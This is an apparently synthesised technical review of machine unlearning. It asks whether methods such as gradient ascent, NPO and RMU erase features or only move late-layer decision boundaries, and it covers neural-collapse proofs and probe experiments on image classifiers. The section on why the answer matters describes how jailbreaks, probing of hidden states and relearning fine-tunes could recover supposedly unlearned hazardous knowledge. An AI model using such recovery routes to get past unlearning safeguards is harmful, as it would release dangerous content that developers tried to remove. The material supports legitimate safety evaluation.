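# Does unlearning change a model's late-layer decision boundary or its early features?

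## What unlearning is and what the two accounts claim

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. It applies to both image classifiers and large language models. A person may want their details removed from a model, a publisher may object to a copied book in the training data, and a developer may want to remove a model's ability to explain how to handle a pathogen. The forget set is the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest of the training data, whose influence should stay.

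One sure way to unlearn is to delete the forget set and train again from scratch. The retrained model is the standard for judging other methods. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines this standard strictly. Because training involves chance, unlearning is exact only if it produces the same distribution of weights as retraining would, and agreement on a finite set of prompts does not show that. Retraining a large model for every request costs too much, so most methods approximate it by briefly adjusting the existing weights. Researchers have mostly checked the approximation by looking at outputs, but two models can give the same outputs for different internal reasons. The dispute is about what unlearning changes inside the model.

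### From hidden state to answer

A deep network works in layers, each of which turns one vector, called a hidden state, into the next. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, write an image classifier as f(x) = Wh(x) + b. Here h(x) is the hidden state that the feature layers compute for image x, and each class j has a row of weights wⱼ in W and an offset bⱼ in b. This last linear map, the output layer, gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score. The decision boundary between classes j and k is the flat surface in the space of hidden states where their scores are equal, so that (wⱼ − wₖ)·h + bⱼ − bₖ = 0.

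A model can therefore stop labeling a picture of a cat as "cat" in two ways. The feature layers can produce a different hidden state that lies on the other side of the decision boundary, or the boundary can move while the hidden state stays the same. For example, lowering the offset of the cat class far enough moves the boundary so that the model never predicts "cat", without changing any hidden state.

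Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. In every layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a small feed-forward network then processes each vector separately, and the layer adds both results to the vector that came in. After the last layer, the vector at the final position, called its hidden state, goes through a normalisation and then the output layer, here called the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) writes a token's score as the inner product of its row with the normalised hidden state. The model picks the next token from these scores, appends it to the text and repeats the process.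 Researchers can also apply the output layer to the hidden state of a middle layer, a technique called the logit lens, to see which token that state already favours.

A flat surface separates the final hidden states where a language model favors "Paris" from those where it favors "Rome", and the same is true for any two tokens. But the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and an answer usually takes several, so no single surface divides what a model can answer from what it has forgotten. The term "late-layer decision boundary" has a looser meaning in a language model. In a model with 32 layers, for example, layers 21 to 32 and the output layer can be treated as one function from the layer-20 hidden state to a token. The boundary is the surface in layer-20 space where that function's output changes from one token to another. This surface is curved, and it depends on the surrounding text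 because the later layers still attend to other positions. Training layers 21 to 32 can move the boundary without changing any layer-20 hidden state.

Whether unlearning changes the features or the decision boundary depends on the layer chosen to separate them. Suppose unlearning alters the hidden states from layer 25 of 32 onward. The features are intact and the boundary has moved if the division is at layer 20, but the features themselves have changed if it is at layer 30. Kim and colleagues divide the model less arbitrarily, into formation, in which the layers build the answer into the hidden state, and readout, in which the remaining layers decode it into scores. They locate the border separately for each input.

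### The methods and the benchmarks

Most of the evidence concerns a handful of methods. Gradient ascent adjusts a model's weights to raise the loss, a measure of error, on the forget set, whereas ordinary training lowers it. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) points out that unconstrained gradient ascent wrecks the model. GradDiff counters this by minimising the retain-set loss minus the forget-set loss, but the two terms are hard to balance.

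Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to disprefer the forget-set answers. It compares each answer's probability with its probability under the original model, and lowers it less forcefully as the answer becomes less likely. SimNPO replaces this comparison with a correction for answer length.

A gentler family of methods trains the model to say "I don't know". In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) paired each forget-set question with one of a hundred wordings of that reply and trained on these pairs together with retain data. Later work often uses a preference objective instead, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the true answer as the rejected one.

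RMU instead trains the weights so that, at a chosen layer, usually in the middle, hidden states for forget-set text move towards a fixed random vector, while those for retain-set text stay close to the original model's. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) described a first form of the method with a less arbitrary target. It pushed the model along the difference between the hidden states for "You are a novice at" some topic and "You are an expert at" it.

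RMU thus applies its loss to hidden states, while all the other methods above apply theirs to outputs. A loss on the output probabilities sends gradients back through every layer, so gradient ascent or NPO may change any of them, and which ones they do change has to be measured. A loss on the hidden state of one middle layer can train only that layer and earlier ones. Output methods for image classifiers include gradient ascent and training on forget-set images with random labels.

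Three benchmarks recur in work on language models. TOFU contains 20 question-and-answer pairs about each of 200 invented authors; researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 authors and then make it unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of them. MUSE covers the removal of text from books and news, and tests privacy as well as memorised content. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, so an accuracy near 25% is chance level.

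TOFU and WMDP support different kinds of conclusion. With TOFU, a model fine-tuned only on the authors not being unlearned stands in for the retrained model, and training it takes little compute. However, the knowledge to be removed was learned in only a few epochs of fine-tuning. The hazardous knowledge that WMDP tests comes from pretraining, from documents that nobody has fully listed, and there is normally no retrained model to compare with. It is unclear whether the two kinds of knowledge are stored at the same depth, so a result about layers on TOFU may not hold for WMDP.

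### The two accounts and their predictions

On the late-layer account, unlearning changes how the late layers map hidden states to outputs but leaves the hidden states of the early and middle layers nearly unchanged, even for forget-set inputs. The clearest statement of this account for language models comes from Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*. They describe the middle layers as a space of concepts that all languages share and the late layers as turning those concepts into words in one language, and they argue that unlearning acts mainly on the late layers.

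According to the feature-change account, unlearning alters the hidden states that encode the forgotten content, so the late layers no longer receive the information needed to produce it. Li and colleagues made a claim of this type about the first version of RMU, which they believed altered the model substantially rather than merely masking the knowledge.

The table sets out what each account leads one to expect from five kinds of test.

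| Test | Late-layer account | Feature-change account |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states, original against unlearned model, layer by layer | High through the early and middle layers, falling in the last third | Falling from the layers that encode the forgotten content |
| Probe on early and middle hidden states | Reads the forgotten content about as well as in the original model | Does no better than on the retrained model |
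| Activation patching: the unlearned model's middle hidden state placed in the original model | The original model still gives the answer | The answer fails, as it does with the retrained model's hidden state |
| Relearning | The content returns quickly, even if only the late layers train | The content returns about as slowly as the retrained model learns it afresh |
| Unlearning with only the late layers free to train | Forgets as well as training every layer | Forgets less, or less durably, than training every layer |

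All of these tests are harder to interpret than the table suggests. For similarity, a common measure is centred kernel alignment, which compares which inputs lie close together in two sets of hidden states and equals 1 when the arrangements match. The meaning of the score depends on which model is used as the reference. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) observe in *Erased, but Not Gone* that comparing the unlearned model with the original shows how much it changed, but only a comparison with retrained models shows whether it changed in the right way. A model could score low against the original merely because unlearning damaged it.

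Probe results also need to be compared with those of a model retrained without the forgotten data, because a network that has never seen a class can still have features that separate it from the others. Gao and colleagues retrained a classifier on the image set CIFAR-10 without one of its ten classes. Its output accuracy on that class was 0%, but a linear probe on its last hidden states reached 77.35%, against 94.02% for the original model. Probe accuracy well above chance therefore doesn't prove that unlearning failed. Whether it failed is open to argument when the probe's accuracy falls between the retrained model's and the original's.

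Patching comes closest to a causal test because it checks whether a hidden state is enough to produce the answer. Success is strong evidence that the content is there, but failure is weaker evidence that it is gone, because unlearning may have converted the content into a form that the original model's later layers cannot read.

The result of a relearning test depends on both how much of the content survived and how easily the model learns in general, so the retrained model is again needed for comparison. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) prove in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* that two models with identical outputs but different features can disagree after one training step on the output layer. A relearning test can therefore reveal differences that no output test shows, but such a difference may be a feature that the retrained model has and the unlearned model lacks,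 rather than leftover content. Matching the retrained model may even require features that the original model never had, a possibility that neither account, as usually stated, allows for.

Layer-restricted training tests which layers are sufficient for unlearning. If training only layers 22 to 32 of 32 produces the same outputs as training all of them, then changing the late layers alone can produce those outputs. But the late layers may not be responsible for the outputs when all layers are trained.

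The same account need not hold for every unlearning method. RMU is designed to change hidden states at a chosen layer, so if that layer is layer 7 of 32, the late-layer account is false for RMU by design. The late-layer account is an open hypothesis mainly for methods that apply a loss to the model's outputs.

### Weights, hidden states and readable content

Discussions of late-layer unlearning often combine three claims: that the weights changed mainly in late layers, that the hidden states changed mainly there, and that the forgotten content is still readable from earlier layers. Each claim supports the next, but not the one before it. Because computation runs forward through the layers, changing only the weights of layers 25 to 32 leaves the hidden states after layers 1 to 24 exactly as they were for the same text. A probe can therefore still read from those hidden states whatever it could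 read before.

Late differences in hidden states do not show that the edit was made in a late layer, because a small change to the weights of layer 5 may barely affect the hidden states over the next twenty layers and then have a large effect at layer 28. Hidden states can also change a lot while their content remains readable. For example, adding the same vector to all of them preserves every distance between them, so a probe needs only a new offset.

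*Unmerge* (2026) provides evidence only about the weights. It computes the unlearning edit separately for each layer. On ResNet-50, an image classifier, leaving the first 35 or even 40 of its roughly 50 convolutional layers unedited kept the drop in accuracy on the forget set and improved accuracy on retained and test data by 2 to 5 points. The paper attributes this to the kind of request, since a whole class is easiest to separate in the layers that encode whole objects. Its prediction that a request about a colour or texture would call for editing earlier layers is reasonable, but the ResNet-50 experiment does not test it.

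*Unlearning Comparator* (2025), which presents a visual tool for comparing unlearning methods, goes from one claim to another in its case study. After unlearning with random labels, the forgotten class still formed its own cluster. The analysts took this to indicate that the features had largely survived and that only the final classification layers had changed much. The cluster supports the first conclusion, but they would need to examine the weights to support the second. A separate chart of similarity by layer placed a related method's changes in the final layers, but it compares hidden states, not weights.

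Suppression stops content from appearing in a model's outputs, while erasure also makes it unrecoverable from the hidden states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) reports that content can still be recovered from hidden states when the outputs suggest it has been forgotten, so suppression can occur without erasure. A change in features is not necessarily erasure, because the altered hidden states may hold the old content in a new form.

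### Why the answer matters

In the standard privacy case, which Maini and colleagues describe, a private individual mentioned in a single Wikipedia article wants their data removed from a model that can answer questions about them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws give people rights to erasure, but nobody has settled what counts as erasure inside a network. If unlearning changed only the late layers, the person's details remain in the model for anyone with the means to look. Xiang and colleagues add that if the change sits in layers that handle one language, recovering the facts may take only a question in another language. A change to the shared middle layers would give a materially stronger guarantee.

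For hazardous knowledge, the case for unlearning depends almost entirely on erasure. Li and colleagues note that users can get past refusal training with the right adversarial prompt, called a jailbreak. They argue that an unlearned model is safer because it lacks the knowledge to help even when jailbroken. This argument fails if the knowledge is still in the model and only the late layers have changed. Unlearning would then be another refusal mechanism, possibly a sturdier one, and a jailbreak might defeat it in the same way.

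How much this matters depends on what an attacker can access. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) ranks types of forgetting by the attackers they withstand. Suppression works only against people who see just the model's outputs, and only under standard conditions. Weakening the content in the hidden states makes recovery harder for people with partial access to the internals, but doesn't prevent it. Someone who downloads the weights can run probes, patch hidden states or retrain the model to relearn the content at leisure, so only erasure offers much protection for openly released models. A company that keeps its weights private might accept suppression, unless it also sells fine-tuning, which lets customers attempt relearning without having the weights.

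## Proofs that outputs can change while features stay the same

Lowering a class's offset is an obvious way to stop a classifier from predicting it. Gao and colleagues prove that gradient ascent, a method used in practice, leads to a similar result if only the output layer can change. A theorem for language models in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* bounds how much information a hidden state can hold without revealing it in the next token. Both results depend heavily on their assumptions.

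### Neural collapse

Gao and colleagues start from neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan, Han and Donoho described in 2020. It appears when a classifier is trained until its error on the training set is close to zero. The last hidden states of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point, the class mean. The class means, taken relative to their common average, become equally long and spread as far apart as they can, so every pair forms the same angle. With K classes the cosine of that angle is −1/(K−1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Each class's row of output weights also lines up with that class's mean. As a result, picking the class with the highest score amounts to picking the class with the nearest mean.

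### Why gradient ascent reverses a weight vector

Proposition 1 concerns forgetting class k in a collapsed classifier without offsets. The loss is the average error on the retained classes, minus the error on class k, plus a weight-decay penalty of strength λ on large output weights. The proposition assumes that the class means do not move during unlearning, so only changes to the output weights can reduce the loss.

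Let μⱼ be the mean of class j, and pⱼ(μ) the probability that the model gives class j for a hidden state at μ. At a minimum the derivative with respect to the row wₖ is zero, which gives

λwₖ = −(1 − pₖ(μₖ))μₖ − (1/(K−1)) Σ pₖ(μᵢ)μᵢ,

where the sum runs over the retained classes i. The first term comes from gradient ascent. The score of class k at its own mean is wₖ·μₖ, and the quickest way to lower it is to move wₖ directly against μₖ. The second term comes from the retained images, which push wₖ away from their own means. By symmetry pₖ(μᵢ) has the same value q for every retained class. The means of all the classes sum to zero, so the retained means sum to −μₖ, and the second term becomes a small push back towards μₖ. Apart from a positive scale factor, what remains is

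wₖ = −(1 − γ)μₖ, with γ = pₖ(μₖ) + q/(K−1).

The row now points exactly opposite to the mean it used to match. The same calculation for a retained class i gives a row proportional to αμᵢ + βμₖ, where α, β and γ lie between 0 and 1 in the proposition. The μₖ term appears because raising the other classes' scores at μₖ also makes class k less likely there. Without weight decay the loss has no minimum, because lengthening the reversed row always lowers the probability of class k further.

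The hidden state of a training image of class k is μₖ. Its cosine with wₖ is −1, and its cosine with every other row is higher. A model that picks the class with the highest cosine therefore never picks k for these images, so its accuracy on the forget set is zero, which proves Corollary 1.

### An example with three classes

Take three class means of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other: m₁, m₂ and m₃. The inner product of any two is −0.5. Before unlearning the rows equal the means, so an input at m₁ scores 1 for class 1 and −0.5 for each of the others. Now keep the features fixed and set

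w₁ = −0.5m₁, w₂ = 0.9m₂ + 0.1m₁, w₃ = 0.9m₃ + 0.1m₁.

For an input at m₁, class 2 scores 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 = −0.35. The other scores follow in the same way.

| Hidden state | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Class 3 score | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m₁ | −0.5 | −0.35 | −0.35 | 2 or 3 (tie) |
| m₂ | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.5 | 2 |
| m₃ | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.85 | 3 |

Class 1 doesn't have the highest score at any of the three means, and the model still labels classes 2 and 3 correctly. The hidden states haven't changed, so an image of class 1 is still at distance 0 from m₁ and about 1.73 from the other two means, and choosing the nearest mean still identifies it. Putting m₁, m₂ and m₃ back as the rows restores the original classifier.

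However, the decision boundary has moved so that the model now gives the forgotten label, class 1, to images that look half like class 2 and half like class 3. The hidden state halfway between m₂ and m₃ is −0.5m₁, where class 1 scores 0.25 and the other two classes score 0.175 each. Corollary 1 does not rule this out because it covers only training images whose hidden states have collapsed onto their class means.

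The corollary also compares cosines, whereas an ordinary classifier compares raw scores, which depend on the rows' lengths too. The stated ranges of α, β and γ do not guarantee the same result for raw scores. With γ = 0.9, for example, w₁ = −0.1m₁. Class 1 then scores −0.1 at its own mean while the other classes score −0.35, so the classifier still picks class 1 and has forgotten nothing. The ranges also allow errors on the retained classes. If w₁ = −0.9m₁ and w₂ = 0.4m₂ + 0.1m₁, an image at m₂ scores 0.45 for class 1 and 0.35 for class 2. The equations for the minimum constrain α, β and γ more tightly than the ranges do, so these cases may never arise in training. Still, the evidence that retained accuracy survives comes from Gao and colleagues' experiments rather than from the corollary.

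### What happens if the features can move

The assumption that class means stay still is itself in dispute. Gradient ascent does not favour the output layer. In the example, the original model gives class 1 a probability of about 0.69 at m₁. Per unit of step size, the ascent term then pushes the row w₁ by −0.31m₁ and the hidden state by −0.46m₁. If the earlier layers are free to train, the ascent term pushes the image away from its class mean at least as strongly as it pushes the row. Those layers can't move the image freely, because they also serve the retained classes, and how far they will move it has to be measured in experiments.

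*Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) instead analyses gradient ascent on the first-layer weights, which compute the features, so all the unlearning happens there. Part of the proof adds a small correction after the ascent step and shows that each affected neuron's input keeps its sign for the other training points, so the same neurons stay switched on for them. The two proofs are compatible because each allows a different layer to change. Neither shows how unlearning is divided between layers when every layer can train.

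### Information that the output layer ignores

Theorem 1 in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* compares how much a language model's final hidden state, R, reveals about sensitive content, S, with how much the next token it produces, Z, reveals. S could be the correct answer to a question about a forgotten author. The context, C, is the prompt and the tokens generated so far. The comparison uses mutual information, where I(S; R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about S.

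The derivation picks one direction v of length 1 in the space of hidden states and splits R along it:

R = r₀ + (μ_S + ζ)v + ξ.

Here r₀ is the average hidden state. The term μ_S is the average position along v of hidden states with content S, so it encodes the answer. It is a number, unlike the class means above. The term ζ is the remaining scatter along v, with variance τ², and ξ is the part at right angles to v. Any hidden state can be split this way.

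Moving R a distance d along v adds d·Wv to the scores, where W is the output layer's weight matrix. The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score doesn't change those probabilities, so only differences between the entries of Wv can affect the output. The direction v is ε-insensitive if subtracting some constant from every entry of Wv leaves no entry larger than ε in absolute value. Suppose there are three tokens and Wv = (2.01, 2.00, 1.99). Subtracting 2 leaves entries of at most 0.01 in absolute value, so v is 0.01-insensitive. A move along v raises all three scores almost equally and barely changes the probabilities.

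The theorem assumes that ζ follows a normal distribution and that ζ and ξ are independent of both the context and the content. It then gives two bounds:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²)

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ_S)

N(μ_S) is the entropy power of μ_S, the variance of a normal distribution with the same entropy. The lower bound therefore depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, and is higher when different answers are spread widely along v and the scatter is small. The upper bound depends on the same spread multiplied by ε². If μ_S is normal with variance 9, τ² is 1 and ε is 0.01, the hidden state holds at least 1.15 nats of information about the answer, while the next token gives at most 0.0009 nats once the context is known. If ε is zero, the next token gives no information about the answer beyond the context, and the lower bound is unchanged.

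The proof of the lower bound uses only the position along v, which is μ_S + ζ, and applies a standard inequality for the entropy of a sum. The proof of the upper bound compares two possible answers whose average positions are a distance d apart. Their scores differ by d·Wv, of which at most εd affects the output distribution. A lemma then bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two output distributions by ½ε²d², and averaging over pairs of answers gives ε² times the variance.

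The assumptions fit a real language model poorly. A forgotten answer is often a year or a name from a finite list, in which case μ_S takes only finitely many values, its entropy power is zero, and the lower bound falls to zero. This weakens the bound more than the conclusion, because if two answers lie six standard deviations apart along v, a threshold between them still picks the right one about 99.9% of the time.

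The upper bound has a deeper problem because it conditions on the context, and a language model computes its hidden state from the context alone. Once the context is fixed, the output token depends only on chance, so it carries no further information about the true answer. I(S; Z | C) is therefore zero for every model, including the original one that answers every question correctly. The proof gets a bound that depends on ε only by letting the hidden state vary with S while the context stays the same, which conflicts with the paper's definition of the hidden state R as a function of the context C.

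The lemma holds without these assumptions and is enough to support the main idea. Two hidden states six units apart along a 0.01-insensitive direction give output distributions with a divergence of at most 0.0018, although a probe could easily distinguish the states. Such a direction is easy to create by replacing W with W − (Wv)vᵀ, where vᵀ is v written as a row. The new matrix sends v to zero, so ε is exactly zero, and the replacement changes no hidden state.

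So suppression without erasure is also possible in a language model, but this doesn't establish whether training produces it through the output layer. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* attributes its probes' success in recovering forgotten content to an insensitive output layer, but recovering the content doesn't measure ε. The theorem also treats all the transformer layers as part of the representation, so a change in the late layers counts as a change to the representation, whereas under the late-layer account it counts as moving the decision boundary.

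### Facts share their output weights

Reversing one row of an image classifier's output weights affects mainly one class, but a language model has no separate row for each fact. Suppose the forget set contains the fact that an invented author was born in Rome. The model also uses the row for "Rome" to answer questions about the capital of Italy, ancient history and cheap flights. Moving that row away from the hidden state that follows the question about the author would also lower the score of "Rome" in those contexts, to the extent that their hidden states are similar. The hidden states have something in common, because each has to make "Rome" score higher than the rest of the vocabulary.

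An edit ΔW to the output layer would be perfectly selective if it changed the scores for forget-set hidden states and left ΔW·h = 0 for every retained hidden state h. This is possible only if the forget-set states have some component that no linear combination of retained states can reproduce. Hidden states in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, and the millions of hidden states from ordinary text almost certainly span all of them. If so, no perfectly selective edit exists, and any edit has to trade forgetting against damage to retained outputs. The same limit applies to the edit that makes the output layer ignore v. That edit affects every prompt, so it is harmless only if the outputs for retained content don't depend on v.

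The late layers are less constrained. Their attention can still draw on the author's name, and their feed-forward networks can use that information, so they can process the question about the author differently from the one about Italy before either reaches the output layer. If unlearning in a language model is selective and leaves early and middle features unchanged, the change must therefore be largely in the late transformer layers. This argument rests on the architecture and does not rule out a small contribution from the output layer.

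This restriction doesn't apply to unselective methods. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B on TOFU and found that its effect in the output layer was large and did not settle near zero. They suggest that this layer keeps rescaling the scores to reduce a loss that has no lower limit. One would expect this rescaling from Gao and colleagues' loss without its weight decay, and it is consistent with gradient ascent's record of wrecking the whole model.

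There is also some evidence that training only the final layers isn't enough for unlearning. *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025) reports large gradients in the final layers of a language model, but unlearning worked poorly when only the last two layers could train. Its proposed method leaves those two layers out.

### Where output losses make their changes

Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, measured how the gradient of the forget-set loss, a loss on the outputs, is distributed over depth when every layer can train. In ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, about 92% of the gradient's squared length lay in layers 10 to 18, which make up the last two of the network's four stages and the output layer. They describe this as concentration in the late layers and use it to explain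 why an unlearning method's choice of which weights to train made no measurable difference.

The 92% is less striking given that the same layers hold about 94% of the weights in a standard ResNet-18, whose later stages have far more channels. Per weight, the squared gradient is slightly smaller in these layers than in the earlier ones. Layers 10 to 18 also make up half of the network rather than its last third.

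Habbati and colleagues then froze the last stage and the output layer and trained only the layers before them. The model still stopped predicting the forgotten class. This is the reverse of Proposition 1, because the boundary was fixed and the hidden states had to move across it. A linear probe could still separate the forgotten class, as it could whichever layers they trained.

For language models, Wang and colleagues found the largest effects near the input. They measured the effect in each of three groups of layers as the inner product of the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's error. With both gradient ascent and NPO, the effect was larger in layers 1 to 11 than in layers 12 to 22 or 23 to 33, in their numbering. Llama-2-7B's transformer layers are all the same size, so the number of weights can't explain the difference. This is the most direct evidence against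 the idea that output losses act mainly on late layers.

However, this measure has limits. When gradient ascent is judged by its error on the forget set, the two gradients are opposites, so the measure is minus the squared length of the gradient. The most extreme values came between steps 20 and 40 of about 60, when the model was already losing its general abilities, so the early-layer effect may partly reflect damage from gradient ascent. This explains less of the result for NPO, which is gentler. A large gradient also does not necessarily mean a large change in the weights, because optimisers such as Adam, common in language-model training, rescale the step for each weight.

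Measurements of the weights suggest the opposite, but they come from rather different procedures. In *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tune the base model on the forget set alone and calculate how each weight changed. They then subtract a rescaled version of that change from the full model, without using an unlearning loss. The resulting changes to the attention weights grow with depth. Since the subtracted change comes from ordinary training, this pattern mostly shows where fine-tuning stores new facts.

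*One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026) applies an unlearning loss to models that take both images and text, training only small added matrices while the base weights stay frozen. The updates were disproportionately large in the last eight of 32 layers, which the paper interprets as a change in the decision boundary. The size of a weight change is weak evidence for that interpretation. The training also targeted harmful behaviour, not facts, and one of the two main automated measures of success counted refusal phrases such as "I cannot", so the late updates may come from learning to refuse.

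Even if changes were clearly concentrated in late layers, that would not prove that unlearning was superficial, because retraining can produce the same pattern. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared hidden states on the image dataset CIFAR-100 and found that, after both unlearning and retraining, early layers remained very similar to the original model's while later layers changed more.

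## Experiments on image classifiers

Retraining a small image classifier takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it many times. They can therefore check whether unlearning changed the features and whether it changed them as retraining would have.

### Moving the boundary or keeping it

*Boundary Unlearning* (2023), by Min Chen and colleagues, proposed forgetting a class quickly by shifting the decision boundary. One version, Boundary Shrink, trains the model to label each forget-set image as a neighbouring class. This training can alter every layer, so it may change more than the boundary. Yong and colleagues later ran Boundary Shrink on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and found that the hidden states broke down in earlier layers as well as in the last ones. Accuracy on the retained classes fell from 98.35% to 84.27%, and the model still recognised 13.55% of the forget-set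 images. Other settings might have done less damage, but in this run Boundary Shrink disturbed the features more than most rival methods did.

In *Learning to Unlearn*, Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the decision boundary where it was. Their method forgets individual images (the forget set) rather than whole classes, and needs only the model and those images. It uses gradient ascent to make the model misclassify them. To limit other changes, it also makes adversarial examples, which are copies of the forget-set images altered slightly so that the original model gives them a chosen wrong label. Training on these copies with their wrong labels holds the old boundary in place. A further penalty discourages changes to weights that matter little for the forget set.

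Cha and colleagues compared hidden states layer by layer and concluded that the model had forgotten high-level features of the deleted images but kept its decision boundary. This contradicts the late-layer account if the features extend to the output layer, but fits it quite well if they end two-thirds of the way through the network, because high-level features form in the late layers. The model kept its boundary partly because the method trains it to do so.

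Their goal also differs from retraining. A model retrained without a few pictures of dogs can still recognise dogs and will label most of those pictures correctly. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* reports that three kinds of vision transformer, retrained without 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, still classified 86% to 94% of those images correctly. A third of the images were chosen because models tend to memorise them. A model that gets all 3,000 wrong has gone well past the effect of retraining, so its altered features can't show what faithful unlearning looks like. Forgetting a whole class gives a cleaner test, because the retrained model's accuracy on that class is zero.

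### What a probe recovers

Gao and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. They made each network forget between one and twenty classes and averaged the results over five to ten choices of which classes to forget. After unlearning, they froze the network and trained a new linear layer, the probe, on its last hidden states, using correctly labeled images from every class. In ResNet-18, the probe takes the hidden state after layer 17 of 18 as input.

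Four of their methods reliably brought output accuracy on the forgotten classes close to zero: random-label unlearning, SalUn, SCRUB and NegGrad+. SalUn is a version of random-label unlearning that updates only the weights most important to the forget set. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to match the original's outputs on retained images and diverge from them on forget-set images. NegGrad+ combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set.

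Random-label unlearning of one CIFAR-10 class cut the model's accuracy on that class from 93.98% to 0%. The probe still reached 92.49%, close to its 94.02% on the original model. In a run unlearning the airplane class, output accuracy fell to nearly zero within the first few iterations, while the probe's accuracy barely changed throughout.

The table gives the probe's accuracy on the forgotten classes, in percent. The unlearned models' own outputs were correct on at most 5.5% of the same images.

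| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.02 | 94.00 | 75.00 | 75.90 | 60.80 | 66.08 |
| Retrained | 77.35 | 67.33 | 85.20 | 60.94 | 46.40 | 30.36 |
| Random labels | 92.49 | 90.25 | 79.00 | 72.08 | 58.00 | 57.82 |
| SalUn | 92.57 | 89.63 | 77.80 | 72.66 | 55.60 | 56.52 |
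| SCRUB | 74.79 | 78.23 | 72.40 | 66.92 | 56.00 | 56.90 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.09 | 73.91 | 67.20 | 62.32 | 58.00 | 54.68 |

The retrained model's row is the most important one for interpreting this table. On CIFAR-10, the model scores 92.49% after random-label unlearning and the retrained model scores 77.35%, so only the difference of about 15 points could be retained information.

Even that excess disappears on CIFAR-100 with one class forgotten, where the probe reaches 79.00% after random-label unlearning and 85.20% after retraining. The other methods score lower still. SCRUB, at 74.79%, also shows no excess on CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten. Gao and colleagues attribute the retrained model's high score to the way deep features transfer to new classes. But their headline claim, that a probe recovers nearly the original accuracy, overstates how much the networks kept, because the reference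 is the original model rather than the retrained one.

On CIFAR-100, the retrained model oddly has higher probe accuracy than the original, 85.20% compared with 75.00%. Each figure is an average over only five classes with 100 test images each, and accuracy varied between classes, with a standard deviation of about 6 points for the retrained models and 12 for the originals. The gap may therefore be partly noise. Even so, it is hard to treat probe accuracy as a measure of how much a network retains about a class when a network that was never trained on the class can score higher.

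### Forgetting more classes

When more classes are forgotten, the probe does worse on the retrained model in all three datasets, while its accuracy on the unlearned models falls less or rises. On CIFAR-10, probe accuracy for SCRUB is 3 points below retraining with one class forgotten and 11 points above it with three. On CIFAR-100, random-label unlearning goes from 6 points below retraining to 11 above as more classes are forgotten. When 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes are forgotten, all four methods in the table are 24 to 27 points above retraining, and closer to the original model than to the retrained one.

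This is probably because a retrained network uses features learned from related classes. CIFAR-100 sorts its 100 classes into 20 groups of five. Removing one class leaves four related classes from which the network can learn useful features, but the ten-class experiments removed two whole groups. The Tiny-ImageNet result is therefore better evidence for retained features than the CIFAR-10 result that Gao and colleagues put first, although 92% against 0% looks more dramatic.

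The probe's accuracy on the retained classes supports the same conclusion. When the probe adds the forgotten class back to a retrained CIFAR-10 model, it confuses some retained images with that class. Retained accuracy drops from 94.74% at the output to 90.49% under the probe, and from 95.37% to 85.64% when three classes are missing. After random-label unlearning, the corresponding drops are 0.3 and 1.7 points. These smaller drops indicate that the unlearned network's features still separate the forgotten classes from the retained ones.

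A higher score than retraining does not always mean that the model has retained the forgotten class. Gao and colleagues also classified each image by the nearest class mean, which requires no training. On CIFAR-100 with one class forgotten, this method correctly classified 87.20% of that class's images after random-label unlearning, 70.40% after retraining and 75.00% in the original model. Random-label unlearning therefore scored above retraining on this test, but not on the probe. Because it also scored above the original model, unlearning must have made the class more distinct. Training towards random labels favours hidden states that do not match any particular retained class, which may group the forgotten images together, apart from the other classes.

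If the probe finds a true excess at the last hidden state, the earlier layers must have passed the class information along, so the features survived through the whole network. If it finds no excess there, the information could still be present at layer 10 and have been lost between there and layer 17. SCRUB's score on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't prove that the information was erased from the early or middle layers.

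### Training only the output layer

Gao and colleagues' proof concerns a network whose features stay fixed, and they tested that case by repeating each method while training only the output layer. On CIFAR-10 with one class forgotten, all seven methods they tested this way reduced accuracy on that class to 0.01% or less. Six of the seven also gave higher accuracy on the retained classes than when every layer was trained. With SCRUB, for example, that accuracy was 93.12% instead of 91.37%.

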